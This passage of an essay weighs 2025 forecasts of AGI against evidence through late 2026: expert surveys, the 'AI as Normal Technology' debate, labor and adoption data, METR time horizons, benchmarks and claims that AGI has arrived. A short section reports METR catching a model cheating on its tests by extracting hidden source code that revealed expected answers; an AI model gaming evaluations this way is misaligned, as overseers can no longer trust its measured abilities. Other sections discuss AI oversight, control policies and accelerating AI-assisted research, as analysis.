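The institute cited a second figure from the same survey, that 84 percent considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for AGI. Anyone who thinks so should also doubt that scaling those networks will work, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Either some respondents were inconsistent or they understood the questions differently. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted that ever larger models would be enough to reach AGI, but the exact percentages don't mean much.

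In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did ask about dates in a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a combined forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey one year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060.

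These researchers thought something like AGI by 2027 was possible but unlikely. They might have given Buchanan's version better odds, because their forecast predates reasoning models and "every task" is a harder standard to meet than his "almost any cognitive task". Their forecast had also moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, which suggests that their views were moving toward the columnists'.

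The same survey supports Read. When the question was about machines taking over every *occupation* instead of every task, the 50 percent date was 69 years later, in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The change of wording moved the forecast by far more than the gap between Klein's informants and most of their critics.

### Checking a forecast about code

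Read thought that insiders had been whispering about imminent AGI for so long that even the smartest of them had little credibility on timelines. Outside enthusiasts have also made poor predictions. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu mentioned reviewing futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding both the predictions and the reasoning behind them generally wrong.

Skeptics have also made wrong predictions. Marcus conceded that AI had solved Winograd schemas, a test that asks what a pronoun refers to, sooner than he expected. Zitron drew criticism from people who share some of his doubts. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, was glad that someone was arguing that AI is a financial bubble but wished Zitron did it better. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, she listed his doubts, including whether AI has any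 uses, whether its revenue is real, and whether companies will build the planned data centers. She wrote that he declared so many things impossible that nobody could sort his claims by plausibility.

Most forecasts of AGI are too vague or too distant to check, but in March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in six months and almost all of it in twelve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 107 The Misplaced Hype Machine*, expected rapid progress but would still have bet against this forecast. He couldn't see what Anthropic gained from such hype unless Amodei believed it. That is a reasonable inference, since a forecast that can be proved wrong within months can embarrass a company much sooner than a promise to solve physics.

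Amodei's deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and writing 80 percent of the code isn't the same as doing 80 percent of the engineers' work. Anthropic has every reason to use its own model, yet Claude's share was apparently still below 90 percent fourteen months after the forecast. AI's share was probably lower at most other companies.

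Amodei therefore predicted the direction of change correctly, though he got the timing wrong. Someone who ignored him in March 2025 because he had a product to sell would have missed a very large change in how at least one company writes software.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post had suggested in advance that if Amodei's prediction about code failed, the miss should also count against Anthropic's forecast of AGI by 2026 or 2027, though only weakly, because he had made the remark in passing. The change he expected within six months took more than twice that long. As a rough adjustment, doubling the wait for AGI, counted from early 2025, would move the forecast from 2026 or 2027 to somewhere between 2027 and 2031. One missed prediction is weak evidence for such an adjustment, but the resulting range is later than Klein's listeners were led to expect and much earlier than the AI Impacts respondents'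 2047.

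## Critics who expected gradual change

Read wanted journalists to treat AI as a normal technology but didn't work out what that would mean. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, did so in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take decades to transform the economy. Marcus had argued that the models weren't good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think the economic effects would come slowly even if the models kept improving fast, so a new model's performance neither refutes nor supports their view.

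The word "normal" caused some confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They didn't use "normal" to mean that AI would be dull or its effects easy to predict. They also advised people to treat AI as a tool they can keep under control. Advice is harder to refute than a forecast, because its supporters can always say that nobody followed it.

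### From a model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. They later split use into early adoption and the slower work of reorganizing around the technology.

| Stage | Example from programming | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A better language model | Limited computing power, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
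| Applications | A coding tool built on the model | Costly mistakes, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A programmer starts using the tool | Habit, safety worries, the time it takes to learn what the tool gets wrong |
| Adaptation | Companies write their own software instead of buying it | Changes to jobs, training, management and law |

"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the gap between methods and applications with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars learned in a somewhat similar way. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, where they collected better data, which improved the software. This process took more than two decades because mistakes on the road, unlike mistakes in chess, can kill people. Some knowledge also exists only inside organizations, so developers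 may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm.

Safety concerns also delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They cite as a cautionary example a tool for detecting sepsis from the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in effect it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

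Where safety matters less, many people may try a product without using it much. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, its use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity across the economy was therefore small, at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, even though it implies that AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive.

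Adaptation takes longest, and the main evidence is how factories adopted electricity. Factories once had a single large steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and shafts. Owners who only replaced the engine with electric power gained little. The gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a clear effect in the productivity statistics.

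The analogy with electricity fits adaptation better than it fits the earlier stages. Electricity needed power stations, wires and new machines, whereas AI runs on computers and phones that people already own. AI could reach people much faster than electricity did and still take just as long to change how they organize their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever be able to do every economically valuable task. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. This shift has happened many times, but it depends on people learning the new work before machines do.

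### Why a capable system need not be a powerful one

Narayanan and Kapoor think power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, is a more useful idea than intelligence. Much of the fear about superintelligence comes from picturing a scale of intelligence with mice near the bottom, humans further up and AI eventually far above. But people today are vastly more powerful than their distant ancestors because of their tools, even though their bodies and brains are much the same. The fair comparison is therefore between AI working alone and people working with AI.

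Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that few real cognitive tasks would turn out like chess, where people add almost nothing to what AI can do alone. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. They don't count experiments in which an AI persuades someone to give a bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI can talk people into seriously harming themselves.

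A system's power also depends on what its owners let it do. A bank can have AI prepare payments without giving it authority to send them. It can also keep records of everything the system does and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and checking it. They think competition will mostly encourage such oversight, since unreliable AI is bad for business. Waymo, which introduced driverless cars cautiously, overtook Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its license.

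These critics admit that social media went differently from cars. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but harm is hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm, so neither customers nor regulators punished the companies much. Harm from an AI system that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people would be similarly hard to trace.

The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which worried Buchanan most. A reader could accept all its claims about AI in offices and hospitals and still want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army.

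### Many small defenses

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term nonproliferation for policies that limit powerful AI to a few organizations that governments can watch, such as export controls, licenses for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This approach makes sense if a superintelligence might appear and escape control. But they argue that it can fail all at once, when someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. They add that it leaves everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws, a weakness like the one worms exploited when nearly everyone used Microsoft Windows.

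These critics prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict exactly. Examples include warning systems, better security for hospital computers, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these would help whatever AI turns out to be. But the critics concede that some resilience policies, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. So their approach also depends, though less heavily, on assumptions about what kind of technology AI is.

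Derek Thompson, a journalist, asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI really is normal. He agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought these dangers might justify extraordinary government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they had never relied on slow diffusion to prevent misuse, because an attacker can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption" and start at once. They argued that the risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

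They were fairly optimistic about that. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and are freely available, and on balance they have made software safer. But their account of diffusion suggests that a software company may adopt a new defensive tool within weeks, while a school or a small hospital may take years, for the reasons in the table above, and attackers won't hold off until those institutions catch up. They do say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

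They also estimated that public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. Buchanan also valued a lead for the time it provided, but he hoped export controls could provide more time.

### Printing presses and prices

The day before Roose's column appeared, *Science* published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. They thought the whole discussion of AGI rested on a mistake, and argued that large models are a new way of using information that other people have gathered, like writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies before them, rather than agents on their way to becoming smarter than people.

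Market prices show what they meant. A baker doesn't need to know about a drought in another country, because the price of flour already reflects it. The price leaves out nearly everything about the drought but is still useful. Government statistics similarly compress information about a population, and a language model compresses an enormous amount of human writing and can then rearrange it. A person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants.

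Central banks that watched a few summary figures missed the trouble building in the housing market before 2008. A model that is most accurate about common cases will similarly be worse at rare ones, and may push writers toward the same average style. People eventually built institutions to limit the harm from earlier information technologies, such as libel law for printing and deposit insurance for banks, but Farrell and colleagues stress that this took sustained effort.

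These critics thought that scaling wouldn't turn the models into agents. That was reasonable for models trained only to predict text. It fits reasoning models less well, because developers also reward them for reaching correct answers, and companies have since connected them to tools that let them act. This objection doesn't refute the historical argument, but that argument can't be used to predict how fast AI will change society. Comparing AI to printing also doesn't make AI less important, since printing contributed to the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

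### Workers who can be copied

The best reply to these arguments came from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, whereas "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive." Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors were already asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for approval. Alexander's group cited one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

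Such figures don't distinguish a doctor who asked one question from one who asks twenty a day, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had also found in the 40 percent figure. Alexander and his colleagues answered that hours are a poor measure of importance too, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

They also disputed the lesson of driverless cars, arguing that driving does not inherently take two decades to learn, since a teenager can learn it in a few months of irregular practice. In their view, the software had learned slowly, and later systems might learn faster.

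Their scenario mostly depends on the labs, the government and the armed forces adopting AI quickly. The labs face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. If AI speeds up their research, the next models will arrive sooner and speed it up again. The resulting systems could then help the rest of the economy get past its obstacles. Anthropic's report that Claude now writes most of the company's code is some evidence that AI can speed up the labs' research.

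AI might also differ from electricity by becoming good enough to work as an employee. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, so thousands of owners had to work out how to do it. An AI system that could learn a job as a person does might redesign the workplace without leaving that work to the owner. Once it had learned to run one payroll office, its owner could copy it into the next. New companies could use these systems from the start and would have no old habits to change.

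In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) took the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but denied that it would make human workers redundant overnight, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medical treatment often needs trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and a cleverer researcher can't make the patients' bodies respond any sooner. This is a good point about medicine, but it applies much less to writing software or preparing accounts, which don't depend on biological processes.

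He also presented measurements showing that, over about two years, AI agents from three leading companies had become far more accurate on two benchmarks, but their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, an employer can give it only those tasks. If it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time, someone has to check all of its work. An AI employee that could be copied would be worth much less if someone had to supervise every copy.

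### What both sides accept

The two camps then tried to find a prediction about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, but they still had none after a two-day workshop in July 2025. That November, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team published the resulting article with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft.

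It listed eleven points of agreement. Several concerned policy, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more expertise in government, and not giving AI control of critical systems. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that models might well beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

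They defined "strong AGI" as a system that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. All five expected AI to behave more or less like a normal technology until such a system exists. In return, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

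The AI 2027 team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years later than their April estimates. All five thought the world would probably still look basically the same in early 2029. Klein's informants had expected AGI before then, although they used a less demanding definition. By this measure, some of the best-known believers in short timelines were more cautious than the people who had persuaded Klein.

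The agreement also makes current data harder to interpret. If both sides expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives, slow adoption in 2026 is consistent with both views.

### Firms, profits and code

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. It used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and in late 2025 it broadened the question to any business function. A firm that used a chatbot only for marketing could now answer yes, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported a rise from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same question.

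That is about six percentage points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years, but the pace may well change, since technologies often spread fastest midway through their adoption. The survey also counts firms rather than people, so a firm where one employee used AI once counts as much as one that depends on it.

Large companies have moved faster, but their gains are harder to see. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent, which is striking because even a small effect would count. These are companies' own estimates, though, and McKinsey sells advice about AI. AI might also save a company money without raising its profit, if the company spends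 its first savings on more AI or passes them on to customers as lower prices.

Software is a better test because programmers took up AI early and leave a record of their work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

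The gap is about what one would expect if coding is only part of the job. Narayanan estimated that it is perhaps a third, with the rest spent deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for the result. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, a 180 percent increase, and everything else takes as long as before, a project that used to take 100 hours now takes 12 hours of coding and 67 hours of other work. That is 79 hours in all, so the team can finish about 27 percent more projects. Even if writing code took no time, the team could finish only 50 percent more. The match with 30 percent is partly luck, because a third is a rough estimate and more activity isn't the same as more speed.

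Downloads are an imperfect measure of value because companies write a lot of software for their own use, but they should still have risen if programmers had been releasing much more software that people wanted. The Y Combinator startups that had AI write 95 percent of their code in early 2025 were therefore a poor guide to how much more software the industry would deliver.

### The youngest workers

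The evidence on jobs is mixed. Thompson accepted the gradual view of the labor market in May 2026, noting that unemployment was below 5 percent, economic growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan added that the number of radiologists had grown since Hinton predicted their disappearance, and that the number of translators had been roughly stable even though machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. He and Kapoor also looked at companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers and found that all were under financial pressure. Narayanan chose these examples to support his argument, so they show that automation doesn't have to destroy an occupation, but not how often it does.

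Payroll records studied by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford were more worrying. Although the title begins "No Widespread Displacement," the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

Both findings can be right. If workers under 26 make up 8 percent of an occupation, a 19 percent drop in their number lowers its total employment by only 1.5 percent, which a little growth among older workers would offset. Employers may find it easier not to hire a beginner than to dismiss someone with experience, and beginners do more of the routine work that AI does best.

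The gap may not be entirely due to AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022, and programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI. Payroll records show who has a job but not why others weren't hired. If AI is the cause, the gap should grow as models improve, and it should be wider at firms that use AI heavily than at similar firms that don't.

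### What Klein's prediction would look like

Klein had warned that AI could disrupt labor markets more than anything before it, because of its speed. For that to happen, unemployment among office workers would have to rise sharply within a few years, or many of them would have to change occupations. Neither had happened by the autumn of 2026. The clearest sign of a possible early effect was limited to people at the start of their careers.

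But his prediction depended on AGI arriving, and the two to three years he gave it don't run out until March 2028. Roose gave AI a decade to generate trillions of dollars. The data are stronger evidence against the idea, which both columns encouraged, that rapid improvement in the models would soon bring rapid change everywhere else. Programmers had some of the best AI tools available and used them heavily, but released only about 30 percent more software.

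If AI systems become reliable enough to do the planning and checking too, that limit will disappear. The effect should then appear in software before it reaches most other work, with releases growing about as fast as code and experienced programmers losing jobs along with beginners.

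## What AI progress since March 2025 says about the forecast

In March 2025 Klein put AGI two to three years away, which means between March 2027 and March 2028. As of December 2026 it is too early to say whether he was right, but the results of the past 21 months help show whether his forecast was reasonable. The evidence that models improved quickly is much stronger than the evidence that they improved at work that is hard to test.

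### From an hour to a working week

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* said AI researchers and Wall Street investors were obsessed with METR's chart of the results.

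| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, comes from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced these tasks for METR in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the Astra figure from a report in The Information, which also put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

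METR published the first version of its chart two weeks after Klein's episode, when the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend from one hour would have put models at tasks of about six hours by September 2026, compared with about forty hours in a working week. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but people who assumed in early 2025 that the trend would continue were too cautious. Specialists kept making this mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher looked back at forecasts she had made on 14 January for the whole of 2026. By February, the ones about software already seemed to her much too conservative.

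The individual estimates are far less certain than the general direction. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs tasks that a model fails to find where it starts to fail, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few of them left. It considered any result above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a minimum.

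Cheating also affects the results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An employer would have a similar problem with a worker who found a way to pass inspection without doing the job.

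### GPT-5 and the 80 percent horizon

Progress looked slower in the summer of 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, METR first measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from the previous best of 1 hour 50 minutes, set by xAI's Grok 4. At 80 percent success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on LessWrong, gives these figures.

Several readers took this as evidence against "AI 2027". One pointed out that the scenario's fastest curve required an 80 percent horizon of about four hours by the end of the year, nearly ten times what GPT-5 had achieved. Another noted that GPT-5 scored about 75 percent on a standard test of fixing software bugs, while the scenario had projected 85 percent by the end of that month. They were right that progress was behind the scenario, but AI had not plateaued. The 50 percent horizon roughly quadrupled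 in the six months after GPT-5.

The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons matters more for Klein's forecast than GPT-5 does. If a job consists of ten tasks in a row, a model with an 80 percent chance of completing each one will finish the job about 11 percent of the time. With a 50 percent chance, it will finish about once in a thousand attempts. A person can check the model's work after every step, but then the model isn't doing the job alone.

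### Real work at OpenAI

METR's critics also complained that its tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, listed several differences from ordinary work that METR had acknowledged. A computer can score every task, no task requires dealing with other agents, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes are seldom penalized. Witkin also thought METR had timed too few people and drawn too many of them from its own circle. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that had gone into the tasks but thought it odd to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how long it takes a person. Language models were bad at counting the r's in "strawberry", which takes a person a few seconds.

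Figures from inside OpenAI now allow a comparison with real work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarizes what the company published in November about tasks its researchers hand to AI agents:

| Time a person would need | Completed by agents in March 2026 | Completed by agents in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
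| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to success rates and finding where it crosses 50 percent. A rough version of the same calculation with OpenAI's percentages gives a horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate it doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. But it starts from a much lower base, and two hours is about a twentieth of a working week.

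If METR's figure for Astra keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will by March 2028 succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 32 weeks. If the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about three working days by the same date.

The 80 percent horizon looks even worse. The same curves put it at roughly 15 minutes in both March and October. That estimate is shaky because OpenAI's percentages don't cover tasks anywhere near that short. But the writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finding from OpenAI's data for June to October that the company's 80 percent horizon had grown far more slowly than either "AI 2027" or an extension of METR's chart predicted.

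This is probably because the agents' failures depend on the kind of task as well as its length. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A model can get better at long tasks of a kind it handles well and still fail at short tasks of another kind.

OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. People who trust an agent more will give it harder work, which would make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI also asked 101 staff members what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power.

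### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update included tasks that a computer can't score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", wasn't surprised by these results.

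OpenAI's researchers reported much the same about their own field. They still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. People had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, though some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed certain solutions jointly with an agent. One of them believed he was still better at picking ideas but wasn't at all sure this would last.

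As with the first reasoning models, the gains have been largest where a computer can check the answer. These findings may not count against Buchanan's definition, though. Most people couldn't design a useful test for METR either, so a model that can't is worse than a specialist, but not necessarily worse than "a human". The failures at two-hour tasks count against it more, because a competent engineer completes nearly all such tasks.

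### Mathematics and puzzles

AI has progressed in mathematics well beyond anything Roose could cite. The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch had by then corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but errors can't account for most of a gap of more than 90 points.

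Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, certified the result the next day. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the argument.

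Claude and Alpöge worked on this together. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work with whole numbers. Claude then worked out a crucial part of the construction, and Alpöge wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".

A model has now contributed steps in mathematics that a professional mathematician couldn't supply himself, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's prediction that AI wouldn't replace the best people within a few years. But answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so success there is weaker evidence of how AI would handle a marketing plan or a custody dispute, where there is nothing like the proof checker Lean.

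ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it without instructions. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent, while people could solve every game. In September, the foundation gave Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The scores differ because of the software around the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the lower score, 62.7 percent, came from a standard setup that works the same way for every company's models. The higher score, 99.9 percent, came from an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Without the adapter, Astra loses some of that reasoning between moves. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with rival models, but the higher one is arguably more relevant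 to what Astra can do in a product, where OpenAI is free to keep its reasoning. Astra also needed about half as many actions per level as human players did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Either score is a large improvement in six months on a test designed to resist memorization. That weakens Marcus's claim that models can't apply what they have learned to new cases. It doesn't show that Astra is AGI, as ARC Prize stressed, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

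### The pace inside Anthropic

Many people who think AGI is near expect AI to speed up its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its research pace. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees.

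The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimate that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. It thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of it, though people were still running the research.

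METR's answer may differ from Anthropic's because METR also had scores for newer, unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady rate of progress apart from one jump, with Mythos.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. OpenAI's version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's longer series. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore reflect one company's good year rather than a change across the field. Klein's forecast requires only one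 company to succeed, but acceleration from a good year is less likely to continue than acceleration from a permanent change in how research works.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true and nothing else limited progress, the company should be improving its models 12 times as fast, not twice as fast. The gap is probably partly because employees overestimated the help, as people easily do in an informal poll, and partly because the pace depends on things that faster work doesn't change, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

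Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The public is still in a slightly better position than Klein's listeners were in 2025, because an outside group has now looked at some of the insiders' evidence, though with Anthropic's permission and subject to its redactions.

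### Claims that AGI has arrived

Roose predicted that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came very close to making that claim at the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that people would look back and say AGI was created "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". In an interview about the release he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

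Roose was right, or nearly so, and on time, because Brockman is the president of a frontier lab and was speaking at its launch event. A strict reader could still object that Brockman spoke for himself and that Huang was praising another company's product. Companies are more careful in documents that can get them sued. In *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, Caporal found that 437 of 515 large American companies mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used "AGI" or a similar term.

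The argument about definitions that Roose predicted also took place. AGI Society complained that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a test. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and by that standard Brockman's claim looks premature. Even in the kind of work that suits AI best, OpenAI's own agents were failing about two-thirds of the tasks that take its researchers between half a day and a day.

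Marcus disputed in September that Astra was AGI. In November, after the Riemann proof, Elon Musk went further than Brockman and declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). LeCun's standard includes skills in the physical world, which the columns' definitions mostly left out. By contrast, Sloan's *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026) would date AGI to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3.

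Roose thought such arguments mostly wouldn't matter. They don't change what Astra can do for a company, but whether Klein was right depends on the definition of AGI. AI met Sloan's definition five years before Klein made his forecast, but it still hasn't met the one in OpenAI's charter.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

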